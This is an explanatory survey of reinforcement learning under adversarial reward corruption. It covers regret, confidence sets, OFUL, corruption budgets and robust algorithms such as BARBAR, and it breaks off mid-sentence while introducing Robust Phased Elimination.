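# Robust reinforcement learning under adversarial data corruption: uncertainty-weighted methods for bandits and Markov decision processes

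## What is the learner trying to do in a bandit or a Markov decision process?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, chooses actions, receives numerical rewards and uses the record of both to choose better. Its standard guarantees assume that nobody has falsified the record and that any noise in the rewards averages out to zero. Research on robustness to adversarial data corruption instead assumes that an adversary falsifies some of the rewards or observed consequences of actions, up to a limit on the total corruption. The learner cannot tell which entries are false, but it should still do nearly as well as it would have done on clean data. Uncertainty weighting defends against corruption by giving less weight to observations about which the learner knows little, because a false value does the most damage there.

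An online bookshop might recommend one book to each visitor and record whether the visitor clicks. Most clicks reflect real interest, but some come from bots that a publisher uses to promote its own books. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives click fraud in pay-per-click advertising and malicious users of recommendation systems as practical examples of this problem.

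### Bandits and regret

The simplest model of the bookshop is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one action and sees only that action's reward, so the bookshop finds out whether the visitor clicked on the book it showed but learns nothing about the books it left out. The learner must therefore divide its rounds between exploration (trying actions it knows little about) and exploitation (repeating what has worked). Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, the standard textbook, gives the example of a gambler who has pulled each of two levers five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever has paid $4 on average and the right one $2. The right lever may be worse or may only have been unlucky, and the gambler can find out only by pulling it more.

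In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees some information, called the context, before it chooses an action. In the bookshop example, the context is what the shop knows about the visitor. The reward is an unknown function of context and action, plus noise with mean zero. Theorists usually assume the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer.

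Learning the value of every pair of context and action separately is impractical when there are many contexts. With M contexts and k actions, the worst-case loss grows at least like √(MkT), and Lattimore and Szepesvári note that M can easily be as large as 2¹⁰⁰. The learner therefore has to use one visitor's click to learn about other visitors. The linear contextual bandit allows this by describing each pair with a vector x of d numbers, its features, and assuming that the expected reward is ⟨θ\*, x⟩, the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its own unknown coefficient in θ\*. In the bookshop, the features could mark combinations of a visitor's interests and a book's subject. The expected reward depends only on the vector, so we can describe round t as a choice of x_t from a set D_t of available vectors.

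Regret measures how well the learner does. It is the reward lost over all rounds, compared with always choosing the best available action:

Regret(T) = sum over t = 1, …, T of ( max over x in D_t of ⟨θ\*, x⟩ − ⟨θ\*, x_t⟩ ).

If the best book for a visitor has a 10% chance of a click and the learner shows one with a 7% chance, that round adds 0.03 to the regret, whether or not the visitor clicks. The formula uses expected rewards and excludes noise, so strictly it defines the "pseudo-regret". It also excludes fraud, so a bot's click does not reduce the regret, although it may mislead the learner into choices that increase it.

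A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. With regret of √T, the bookshop loses 100 clicks over 10,000 visitors, or one per hundred visitors, and 1,000 clicks over a million visitors, or one per thousand.

Regret bounds are written in order notation, which ignores constant factors. O(√T) means at most some constant times √T, Ω(√T) means at least some constant times √T, and Θ(√T) means both. Õ(√T) also hides powers of logarithms, for instance of T, which are not always small in practice. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so at a million rounds a bound of √T·(ln T)² is nearly 200 times √T, yet it still counts as Õ(√T). These bounds can therefore be used to compare how fast two algorithms' regret grows, but not to tell which algorithm does better at a particular T.

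### Estimating rewards and measuring uncertainty

The learner has to estimate θ\* from the vectors it has chosen and the rewards it has seen. The usual tool is ridge regression, which looks for the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors, plus a penalty λ‖θ‖² that keeps the coefficients from growing large on thin evidence. The solution has a closed form:

θ_t = Σ_t⁻¹ (r₁x₁ + … + r_{t−1}x_{t−1}), where Σ_t = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_{t−1}x_{t−1}ᵀ.

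Here r_s is the reward in round s and I is the identity matrix. The d × d matrix Σ_t is a summary of where the learner has looked so far, and from it comes the uncertainty of a vector x:

‖x‖_{Σ⁻¹} = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x).

This is roughly one over the square root of the number of past observations in the direction of x. Suppose the bookshop has only two features, one for crime novels and one for poetry, with λ = 1, and has recommended 99 crime novels and 3 poetry books. Then Σ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. The uncertainty is 1/√100 = 0.1 for a crime novel and 1/√4 = 0.5 for a poetry book. For a book halfway between the two, with features (1/√2, 1/√2), it is about 0.36, which is closer to the uncertainty for poetry than for crime. The formula for Σ does not include rewards, so the learner can compute the uncertainty of an observation before it sees the click.

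The uncertainty turns into an error bar through a confidence set, the set of coefficient vectors that are still compatible with the data:

all θ with ‖θ − θ_t‖_{Σ_t} ≤ β.

The set is an ellipsoid centered at the estimate θ_t, narrow in directions the learner has explored and long in the others. Its radius is β. For any θ in the set, the predicted reward of x differs from the prediction under θ_t by at most β‖x‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

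How large must β be for the true θ\* to lie inside? Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved that

β = R √( d ln((1 + tL²/λ)/δ) ) + √λ S

is enough, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all rounds at once. R is the scale of the noise, L the greatest length of a feature vector and S a bound on the length of θ\*. Apart from logarithms and constants, β is about √d. The proof is harder than it looks, because the learner picks its next vector in the light of earlier rewards, so the data are not independent, and several earlier authors had made mistakes by overlooking this. The result may also be close to the best possible: Lattimore, in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, proved that its continuous-time version cannot be improved in general.

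### Optimism and the benchmark of d√T

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues combined this confidence set with a principle known as optimism in the face of uncertainty: act as if the environment were as good as the data allow. Their algorithm, OFUL, updates θ_t and Σ_t in each round and then chooses

x_t = the x in D_t with the largest ⟨θ_t, x⟩ + β‖x‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}.

The first term is the estimated reward and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that 240 of 400 visitors have clicked on one book and 2 of 4 on another. If β is 1 and we ignore λ, the first book has an estimate of 0.6 and a bonus of 1/√400 = 0.05, while the second has an estimate of 0.5 and a bonus of 1/√4 = 0.5. OFUL shows the second book because its highest plausible click rate is 1.0, compared with 0.65 for the first. The learner gains clicks if the second book is good, and otherwise the bonus shrinks and the learner soon stops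 showing it.

The regret bound follows in three steps, on which the analysis of corrupted bandits also relies.

1. While θ\* lies in the confidence set, the optimistic value of the chosen action is at least the true value of the best one. The loss in round t is therefore at most the width of the error bar, 2β‖x_t‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}.
2. The uncertainties cannot stay large. Each new observation multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + ‖x_t‖²_{Σ_t⁻¹}, and with bounded features the determinant can only grow so far. It follows that the squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, add up to at most 2d ln(1 + TL²/(dλ)) over all T rounds. This is the elliptical potential lemma.
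3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. The total regret is thus of order β√(dT), up to logarithms, and with β of about √d this becomes Õ(d√T).

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that if the available vectors fill the cube [−1, 1]^d, then for every algorithm there is some θ\* for which its regret is at least (e⁻²/8)·d√T. Lower bounds of the same order hold for other shapes. *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) proves matching upper and lower bounds of order d√T for the unit sphere. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2025) gives a lower bound for ellipsoids and the first algorithm that attains the optimal rate for them.

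These action sets are all infinite, and a learner with only a few actions to choose from can achieve lower regret. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds of about √(dT log k) for k actions per round. When k is exponential in d, log k is about d, so the rate is again d√T. This rate is the usual benchmark for linear contextual bandits on clean data, and a corruption-robust algorithm should match it when there is no corruption.

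### Decisions with consequences

In a bandit, the learner's current choice does not affect its later options. This does not fit well when a visitor browses several pages, because the first recommendation affects what the visitor looks at next and whether they stay. An episodic Markov decision process includes these effects. Each episode, here one visit, has H steps. At step h the learner sees a state s (the page and the visitor's history so far), takes an action a and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state according to transition probabilities, which depend only on s, a and h and which the learner does not know. When H = 1, the model is a contextual bandit.

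A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state at every step. Its value function V_h^π(s) is the expected reward from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s and following π. The Q-function Q_h^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the learner first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The best possible values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q\*_h(s, a) = expected value of [ reward + max over a′ of Q\*_{h+1}(s′, a′) ],

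where s′ is the next state. Suppose a bestseller brings 0.3 clicks now and 0.1 in the rest of the visit, while the first volume of a series brings 0.2 now and 0.4 later. Their Q-values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the series is the better recommendation although fewer visitors click on it at once. Nothing follows step H, so one can solve the equation backwards from the last step.

The suboptimality of a policy π is V\*_1(s₁) − V^π_1(s₁), the best value from the initial state s₁ minus the policy's own value from that state, both in the uncorrupted environment. Regret over T episodes is the sum of the suboptimalities of the policies the learner used.

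Optimism also works in this setting. The algorithm LSVI-UCB, from *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019), runs one ridge regression per step, from the last step to the first. Each regression's target is the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and the algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, as OFUL does. It requires a linear Markov decision process, in which both expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Its regret over T episodes is Õ(√(d³H⁴T)). In the original paper, the bound is Õ(√(d³H³T)) because T counts steps instead of episodes. The bound does not depend on the number of states. It is polynomial in H, whereas a naive transfer of linear bandit methods leads to regret that is exponential in H.

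### Learning from a fixed dataset

So far the learner has worked online, gathering its own data while its mistakes add to its regret. Often, though, it has only a log of past data, and learning from that log is called offline reinforcement learning. The bookshop, for example, may have records of n past visits, or trajectories, from an older recommender and want a better policy without experimenting on customers. Because the learner takes no actions while it learns, we measure its success by the suboptimality of the one policy it returns instead of by regret.

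Optimism would be a mistake here. An offline learner that overrates a rarely shown book has no chance to try it and find out. The remedy is pessimism, and the algorithm in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) simply flips the sign of the bonus:

Q̂_h(s, a) = r̂_h(s, a) + (estimated mean of V̂_{h+1} at the next state) − Γ_h(s, a).

The hats mark estimates from the data. With high probability, the penalty Γ must exceed the error of the other two terms at every state and action. In a linear model, β‖x‖_{Σ⁻¹} does this for a suitable β. If the learner counts visits to each state and action, a penalty of about H/√(number of visits) is enough, although *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this choice overly pessimistic and favors one that adapts to the variance in the data.

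For the two books above, pessimism reverses the choice. The lowest plausible click rate is 0.55 for the book with 400 showings and 0 for the book with 4, so the learner chooses the familiar one. It may well miss a better book. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly documented regions even where the true value might be high. The loss depends on coverage, which is how well the log represents the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

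### Beyond linear models

Many recommenders use neural networks, which do not describe the reward with a fixed vector of d features. In this setting, the learner starts with a function class, the set of all candidate models it considers. Instead of using ridge regression, it picks the model in the class with the smallest squared error. The dimension d no longer measures how rich the class is, so the theory must use another measure.

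One such measure is the covering number. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) defines an ε-cover as a set of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them at every input. The covering number N is the size of the smallest ε-cover. Consider the functions f(x) = θx, with both θ and x between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many, but for ε = 0.1 the five functions with θ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a cover. No four functions do, so N = 5.

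A confidence set has to be valid for all candidate models at once, so it must widen as the log of the covering number, ln N, grows. In d dimensions, N is exponential in d. For example, Lattimore and Szepesvári cover the unit sphere with at most (3/ε)^d points, so ln N is at most d ln(3/ε), which is d up to a logarithmic factor. On clean data, the regret bound of Ye and colleagues for nonlinear contextual bandits is Õ(√(T · dim · ln N)), where dim is the eluder dimension, which measures how long new inputs can keep surprising a learner that has fitted the earlier ones. For linear functions, both dim and ln N are about d, so the bound is again about d√T.

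## What can the adversary change, and how is the corruption counted?

The bounds above hold when every reward in the record is genuine. Corruption adds one step to each round of the linear contextual bandit. In the version that He and colleagues study, round t runs as follows:

1. The learner sees the set D_t of available feature vectors.
2. The learner chooses an action x_t from D_t.
3. The environment generates the clean reward r_t = ⟨θ\*, x_t⟩ + η_t, where η_t is noise with mean zero.
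4. The adversary, which knows D_t, x_t and r_t, picks a number c_t, the corruption.
5. The learner observes r_t + c_t, without finding out what either part was.

If a bot clicks on a book that a genuine visitor to the bookshop would have ignored, the clean reward is 0, the corruption is 1 and the learner observes a 1. Corruption can also be negative. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), which introduced the model, describes a bot that makes searches to trigger a competitor's ad and then never clicks on it, so that the ad looks unpopular. The "adversary" need not be malicious, as in the paper's example of a restaurant that becomes less attractive for a while because of construction next door.

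In this protocol, the adversary changes only rewards. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2021) also lets the adversary falsify the context. In a Markov decision process, the adversary may also corrupt the transitions.

Regret still counts only clean rewards. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) argues that this is the right choice for click fraud and fake reviews, where the platform wants to do well on the genuine rewards. Lykouris and colleagues had counted regret in corrupted rewards. According to *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020), the two versions differ by at most a constant times the total corruption. Also according to the paper, the choice depends on the application, for example on whether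 a fake ad click benefits the platform.

### Strong and weak adversaries

The adversary in the protocol above is a strong adversary, because it chooses the corruption after the learner acts. A weak adversary must fix the amount c_t(x) that it will add if the learner chooses x, for every action x in D_t, before the learner draws its action. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, the weak adversary knows the learner's past choices, the random rewards of all actions in the current round and the probability that the learner will choose each action, but not which action it will choose.

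Terminology varies between papers. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses "attacks" for a strong adversary and "corruption" for a weaker one, which it calls "medium". It reserves "weak" for an adversary that does not react to the learner.

We measure the damage done by a strong adversary by the amounts it actually adds, and the damage done by a weak adversary by the largest amount it plans in each round:

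C = sum over t of |c_t(x_t)|,

C_∞ = sum over t of ( max over x in D_t of |c_t(x)| ).

A weak adversary can need a much larger budget than a strong one. Suppose the bookshop collects ratings between 0 and 1 and shows a certain poetry book to a random 1% of 10,000 visitors. A rival publisher wants to take 0.5 off every rating the book receives. A strong adversary waits for the roughly 100 visitors who see the book, so it needs a budget of about 50. A weak adversary doesn't know who they will be, so it must plan a false rating for all 10,000 visitors and needs a budget of 5,000. Wang and colleagues make the same comparison for an adversary that lowers the reward of the best action whenever the learner picks it. Depending on the learner's algorithm, a strong adversary may need a budget of only order log T, or T^a for some a below 1, to cause regret proportional to T, while a weak adversary needs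 a budget of order T.

The weak adversary is at a disadvantage only when the learner chooses randomly. OFUL's choice is determined by the past data and D_t, so an adversary that knows both can compute the choice in advance and plan to corrupt only that action, which makes C_∞ equal to C. A learner that never randomizes therefore gains nothing from facing a weak adversary, as Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*.

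### Why timing and measurement are interchangeable

Liu and colleagues also show that we can describe the difference between the two adversaries without mentioning when they act. A strong adversary follows some rule that turns the history and the chosen action into a corruption. Before the learner acts, we can apply this rule to every available action x to get a corruption c_t(x). When the learner then chooses x_t, c_t(x_t) is exactly what the strong adversary would have added. An adversary that commits in advance can therefore do everything a strong adversary can with the same amount of corruption, provided we count only the corruption on the action the learner chooses. The reverse also holds, since an adversary that sees the action can carry out a plan it made earlier.

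We can thus think of a single adversary that always commits in advance, and of C and C_∞ as two ways of measuring its corruption. In this argument, c_t(x) is a shift in the expected reward of x. The adversaries of He and colleagues and of Bogunovic and colleagues also see the noise before they act, so a plan fixed in advance would have to specify a corruption for each possible value of the noise.

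A regret bound that grows with C covers both strong and weak adversaries, and it still holds if we replace C with C_∞, because C is never larger than C_∞. A bound in C_∞ gives no guarantee against a strong adversary with a small C, although a learner that randomizes can sometimes get a better rate against a weak adversary.

### Five measures on one example

Other papers on linear bandits use three more measures, which Liu and colleagues put in order. To compare them, suppose the bookshop has four visitors and two books, and the adversary plans the changes to their ratings shown in the table. Here u_t is the size of the corruption actually added, and m_t is the size of the largest corruption planned.

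| Round | Planned for the crime novel | Planned for the poetry book | Book shown | u_t | m_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | crime | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | +0.6 | −0.3 | crime | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | poetry | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | crime | 0 | 0 |

With T = 4, the five measures are:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | u₁ + … + u_T | 0.6 |
| C_∞ | m₁ + … + m_T | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
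| C_sq | √( T (u₁² + … + u_T²) ) | √(4 × 0.36) = 1.2 |
| C_sq,∞ | √( T (m₁² + … + m_T²) ) | √(4 × (0.64 + 0.36)) = 2 |
| Uniform measure | T × the largest m_t | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 |

Of the five measures, C is always the smallest, the uniform measure the largest, and C_sq,∞ the second largest. C_∞ and C_sq lie in between, and either can be larger. In this example C_∞ is larger, but if the shop had shown the poetry book to the first visitor, C_sq would have been 2 and C_∞ would still have been 1.4.

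*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) describes a plain sum as T times the arithmetic mean of the corruption per round, and a squared measure as T times its root mean square. The two are equal when the corruption is the same in every round. If an adversary plans a change of 0.01 for every action in each of a million rounds, all five measures equal 10,000. The measures differ widely when the corruption is concentrated in a few rounds. A single falsification of size 1 in a million rounds gives C = 1, C_sq = 1,000, and a uniform measure of a million.

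When no falsification is larger than 1, C_sq is at most √(CT). A bound proportional to C_sq may therefore include a factor of √T that the same bound in C would not. Wei and colleagues introduced their squared measure partly to recover known results on misspecified models, where the error is spread over all rounds. An adversary can concentrate its corruption in a few rounds, so a bound in C is more informative for this problem.

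### Counting corrupted rounds

Some papers count the corrupted rounds instead of adding up the sizes of the corruptions. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), C is the number of corrupted episodes, and the adversary selects the rewards and transitions in those episodes. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses a similar model for contextual bandits, in which the adversary chooses up to C rounds and may replace the context and the rewards of all actions in them. Counting is natural when the corruption comes from fake users, each of whom corrupts one round. A compromise between counting and adding up sizes is possible if the shop shows each visitor a ranked list of books. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) measures the corruption in each round by the largest falsification among the items on the list.

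If clean and false rewards both lie between 0 and 1, each corrupted round adds at most 1 to the sum. The sum is then no larger than the count, so a guarantee for the sum also covers an adversary that can corrupt only a limited number of rounds. A guarantee for the count doesn't cover an adversary limited only by the sum, because many small changes can produce a high count and a low sum. For example, an adversary that shifts each of 10,000 ratings by 0.01 has a count of 10,000 but a sum of 100.

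Without limits on the rewards, the count can be far smaller than the sum. For example, one false rating of a million has a count of 1 and a sum of about a million. Wei and colleagues note that if the true means lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is sub-Gaussian, a reward far outside that range is almost certainly false, so the learner can clip it to the nearest plausible value. In the setting of *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026), uncorrupted observations lie between −2 and 2. Clipping to this range limits the effect of any falsification to at most 4.

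A third way to limit the adversary is to cap the fraction of rounds it may corrupt. If it can change a fraction η of the T rounds by at most B each, Bogunovic and colleagues convert this to a total budget of C = BηT. A total budget lets the adversary concentrate its corruption in the early rounds, which are often the most damaging to corrupt because standard algorithms rely on them for exploration. Some authors prevent this by requiring the fraction to stay below η at every point in time. In other models, such as the one in *CRIMED* (2023), the corruption is random and has no upper limit, and regret is again counted in uncorrupted rewards.

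### Misspecification as corruption

A model is misspecified if no candidate in its class is exactly right. Suppose the true expected reward is f(x), and some linear function ⟨θ, x⟩ is within ε of it for every action. The learner then gets the same data as in a perfectly linear environment where an adversary adds f(x) − ⟨θ, x⟩ to the reward of x. This corruption is at most ε per round, so the total over T rounds is at most C = Tε. With this budget, the algorithm of He and colleagues has regret Õ(d√T + dTε).

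The second term eventually dominates. If the linear model is wrong about click rates by up to 0.01, the budget after 10,000 visitors is 100, which equals √T. After a million visitors it is 10,000, which is ten times √T. Misspecification is milder than the worst corruption with the same budget, because the error is a fixed function of the action and cannot be concentrated in the rounds where it would do the most harm. Algorithms designed for misspecification can reduce the second term to √d·Tε.

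The budget can be much smaller if the model is wrong mainly about bad actions. Liu and colleagues study the case in which the error for an action is at most ρ times the reward the learner loses by choosing it. Then C, the sum of the errors on the chosen actions, is at most ρ times the regret R. In outline, if a robust algorithm guarantees R ≤ A√T + B·C, then R ≤ A√T + BρR. When Bρ is at most 1/4, this gives R ≤ (4/3)A√T, with no term proportional to T. The argument would not work with C_∞, which also counts errors on bad actions that the learner avoids.

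For linear bandits, this reduction tolerates a ρ of about 1/d, up to logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues give a specialized algorithm that tolerates about 1/√d, and they prove that no algorithm can in general achieve regret that grows more slowly than T if ρ exceeds this by more than a logarithmic factor.

### Other kinds of robustness

Corruption of the training data differs from two other threats that are also studied as robustness problems. One is an attack on a policy that has finished training. The attacker alters the inputs the policy receives, such as the browsing history a recommender uses to choose items. The policy no longer learns from its rewards, so its robustness depends on how much worse its choices become when its inputs are false.

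The other is a change in the environment after training. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning assumes clean training data and looks for a policy that still does well if the real environment differs somewhat from the training environment. A bookshop might use this approach if it trusts its records but expects next year's visitors to have different tastes. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with the problem it studies, in which the environment stays the same but some of the observations from it are false.

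Fully adversarial bandits are a more closely related problem. An adversary sets all the rewards without any budget, and the learner tries to do as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. Exp3, a standard algorithm for this problem with a finite number of actions, has regret of order √T whatever the adversary does. This guarantee doesn't make corruption-robust algorithms unnecessary, because it measures regret in the rewards the adversary has set rather than the clean rewards. Gupta and colleagues give an example with two actions whose clean rewards are always 0 and 1. In each round, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, so each action gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner that always picks the action with clean reward 0 gets 1 less than the other action in unswapped rounds and 1 more in swapped rounds. Its regret in corrupted rewards therefore stays small,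 even though it loses 1 in clean reward every round.

In a linear bandit, corruption cannot always be described as replacing θ\* with a different vector θ_t in each round, the kind of change that algorithms for adversarial linear bandits allow. Changing the coefficients always shifts the rewards by a linear function of the features, as Liu and colleagues note, but corruption need not have this form. Suppose a crime novel has features (1, 0), a poetry book has features (0, 1) and a book halfway between them has features (1/√2, 1/√2). If the adversary lowers the third book's rating by 0.5 in one round and leaves the other two ratings alone, no change in the coefficients can explain the corruption, because the two unchanged ratings fix both coefficients.

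Di and Gu give two further reasons not to treat the corruption as part of θ_t, which apply even if the adversary has already chosen a new θ_t for the round. First, a strong adversary picks its corruption after seeing the action, so no vector fixed before the action can account for it. Second, regret is defined by the clean rewards under θ_t, so an algorithm that treated the corruption as part of θ_t would be trying to maximize the wrong rewards.

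## Why does a small amount of corruption defeat ordinary regression?

OFUL, the optimistic algorithm for clean data, estimates its coefficients by ridge regression, which doesn't distinguish false rewards from genuine ones. Its confidence set allows for noise, which tends to cancel out over many rounds. An adversary can add corruption that doesn't cancel out and place it where it moves the estimates most.

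### How a false reward moves the estimate

Set λ = 1. If we put the observed rewards ⟨θ\*, x_i⟩ + η_i + c_i into the formula for the ridge estimate, its error splits into three parts:

θ_t − θ\* = Σ_t⁻¹(η₁x₁ + … + η_{t−1}x_{t−1}) + Σ_t⁻¹(c₁x₁ + … + c_{t−1}x_{t−1}) − Σ_t⁻¹θ\*.

The first part comes from noise, the second from corruption, and the third from the penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. On clean data only the first and third exist, and the radius β of about √d covers both. To include θ\* in the confidence set despite the corruption, the learner must add the length of the second part to β. By the triangle inequality, this length is at most

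|c₁|·‖x₁‖_{Σ_t⁻¹} + … + |c_{t−1}|·‖x_{t−1}‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}.

Each falsification therefore counts in proportion to its size times the uncertainty of the observation it falsifies.

Suppose the bookshop has shown a crime novel 10,000 times and a poetry book once, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). With λ = 1, the estimate for a book shown n times is the sum of its rewards divided by n + 1. One false click shifts the estimate by 1/2 for the poetry book, but by only about 1/10,000 for the crime novel. The uncertainties are 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and 1/√10,001 ≈ 0.01, and each shift is the square of the corresponding uncertainty.

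The learner does not know which observations are false. The standard proof therefore assumes the worst about all of them. An observation that is already in the data has an uncertainty below 1, so the sum above is at most C, and a radius of about √d + C is always large enough. The regret of OFUL is of order β√(dT), which now becomes

d√T + C√(dT).

He and colleagues trace the C√T term in earlier bounds to this step. With a million visitors and C = 100, C√T is 100,000, while √T + C is 1,100.

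### Is the failure real or only a loose proof?

The inequality is loose when no single falsification is larger than 1. If an adversary falsifies 100 ratings of one book, each of those observations has an uncertainty of at most 1/√101, so the sum is about 10 instead of 100. In general, the corruption part is never longer than √(c₁² + … + c_{t−1}²), because the matrix that turns observed rewards into fitted ones has no eigenvalue above 1. When each falsification is at most 1, this bound is at most √C. If C is known, the learner can therefore use a radius of √d + √C, which gives regret of order d√T + √(dCT). This is better than C√(dT), but the corruption term still has a factor of √T. Whether OFUL can do better depends on how it sets its radius.

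**A radius that ignores corruption.** Suppose 60% of visitors would click on one book and 30% on another, and an adversary deletes every click on the better book. Its estimate stays at 0, so its optimistic value after n showings is β/√(n + 1). The other book's optimistic value is at least 0.3 as long as its error bar is valid. For two features, a million rounds and a 1% chance of error, β is about 4, so the better book's optimistic value falls below 0.3 after fewer than 180 showings, and OFUL stops showing it. The adversary deletes about 107 clicks, and the shop loses about 300,000 clicks over the million rounds.

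This attack needs a budget of order β² divided by the square of the other book's click rate. Since β² grows like log T, a logarithmic budget is enough to cause regret proportional to T. An attack by Garcelon and colleagues (2020), also with a logarithmic budget, can make a linear contextual bandit algorithm choose any action the attacker wants in almost every round.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) states a lower bound for the same kind of learner, which uses unweighted regression and a radius set for noise alone. The paper is mainly about learning from comparisons, but it reduces this result to a corrupted linear bandit. If the adversary can adapt to the history and its changes to the expected feedback add up to at most C, the learner's regret on some instance is at least of order min(C√T, T), up to logarithms.

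The published proof has a gap. Shi and colleagues set up the reduction and show that averaging several sources of feedback does not remove an error common to all of them. But for the decisive step, they construct no instance. They cite earlier work, including that of He and colleagues, where C√T is an upper bound on regret, which does not show that regret ever gets that large.

The deleted-clicks attack causes regret of order T once C is of order log T, and this is at least as large as the stated bound. For smaller C, C√T exceeds √T by at most a logarithmic factor, and every algorithm already has regret of order √T on some clean instance. The stated bound is therefore correct for a learner that ignores corruption, but it does not apply to one that widens its radius.

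Widening the radius to C protects OFUL against the attack but makes it explore too much even when nobody attacks. Suppose C = 100, T is a million and the click rates of two books differ by C/√T = 0.1. OFUL keeps returning to the worse book until that book's bonus, about 100/√n after n showings, is no larger than the better book's bonus plus 0.1. Ignoring noise, this takes about 220,000 showings and loses 22,000 clicks. For other values of C up to √T, the same construction gives a regret of about 0.22·C√T, so OFUL with this radius can actually incur the C√T term.

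**Any other radius.** Wei and colleagues prove that OFUL has regret of at least order √(CT) in the worst case, however far it widens the confidence set and even if it knows C. Their example has one feature, whose true coefficient is 1, and no noise. In numbers, it could run as follows:

1. In each of the first 100 rounds, the learner chooses between the actions +1 and −1. The adversary changes the rewards to what they would be if the coefficient were −1. Each change has size 2, so C = 200.
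2. In the remaining rounds, up to a million, the available actions are +0.01 and −0.01, and all rewards are genuine.

A round's influence on the regression is proportional to the square of its feature, so it takes 10,000 uncorrupted rounds to undo one corrupted round. The estimate stays negative to the end, and the learner picks the wrong action almost every time. It loses 2 per round at first and 0.02 per round afterwards, for a total of about 20,200. A wider confidence set does not help, because the two actions always have the same uncertainty and therefore get the same bonus.

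The example depends on the available actions changing over time. The adversary corrupts the informative early rounds, and the later rounds provide little information for correcting the error. When the set of actions is fixed, the learner can gather more balanced data.

### Defences for a fixed set of actions

The first defences were for k separate actions without features. Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, which tries the remaining actions in turn and drops an action once its error bar lies entirely below another's. An adversary can get the best action dropped permanently by corrupting the first O(log T) rounds. If the learner knows C, it can prevent this by adding C/n to the error bar of an action tried n times, since corruption cannot move an average of n rewards by more than that. Corruption then adds regret proportional to C, without the factor √T. OFUL with a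 radius of C adds C/√n instead, which shrinks much more slowly as n grows.

When the total corruption C is unknown, the method runs about log T copies of the elimination algorithm, called layers, and chooses layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. A layer chosen with probability 1/C receives about one unit of corruption on average, so its eliminations are reliable. When a slower layer, meaning one chosen less often, drops an action, all faster layers drop it too. But the reliable layer needs about C times as many rounds to reach a decision, and the faster layers may keep choosing a bad action until then, which multiplies the regret by C. The method also needs a weak adversary, because a strong one could save its corruption for rounds that use slow layers.

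Gupta and colleagues replace the factor with an additive term. Their algorithm, BARBAR, runs in epochs and never drops an action permanently, so a good action that the adversary has made look bad can recover. If an action seemed worse than the best by Δ in the previous epoch, BARBAR tries it about 1/Δ² times in the current one, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring the logarithm, that is about 4 tries for Δ = 0.5 and 100 for Δ = 0.1.

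Each epoch uses only the rewards from the previous epoch, which limits how long a falsified reward can do harm. Corruption of C_m in an epoch of N_m rounds shifts each estimate by at most about 2C_m/N_m. The next epoch has at most 4k·N_m rounds, so the resulting loss is of order k·C_m, which adds up to kC_∞ over all epochs. In the worst case the total regret is of order √(kT) + kC_∞, so corruption up to about √(T/k) does not change the order of the regret. BARBAR also assumes a weak adversary and learns about each action separately.

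Bogunovic and colleagues use features and allow a strong adversary. Their Robust Phased Elimination requires a fixed, finite set of actions. In each phase, it works as follows:

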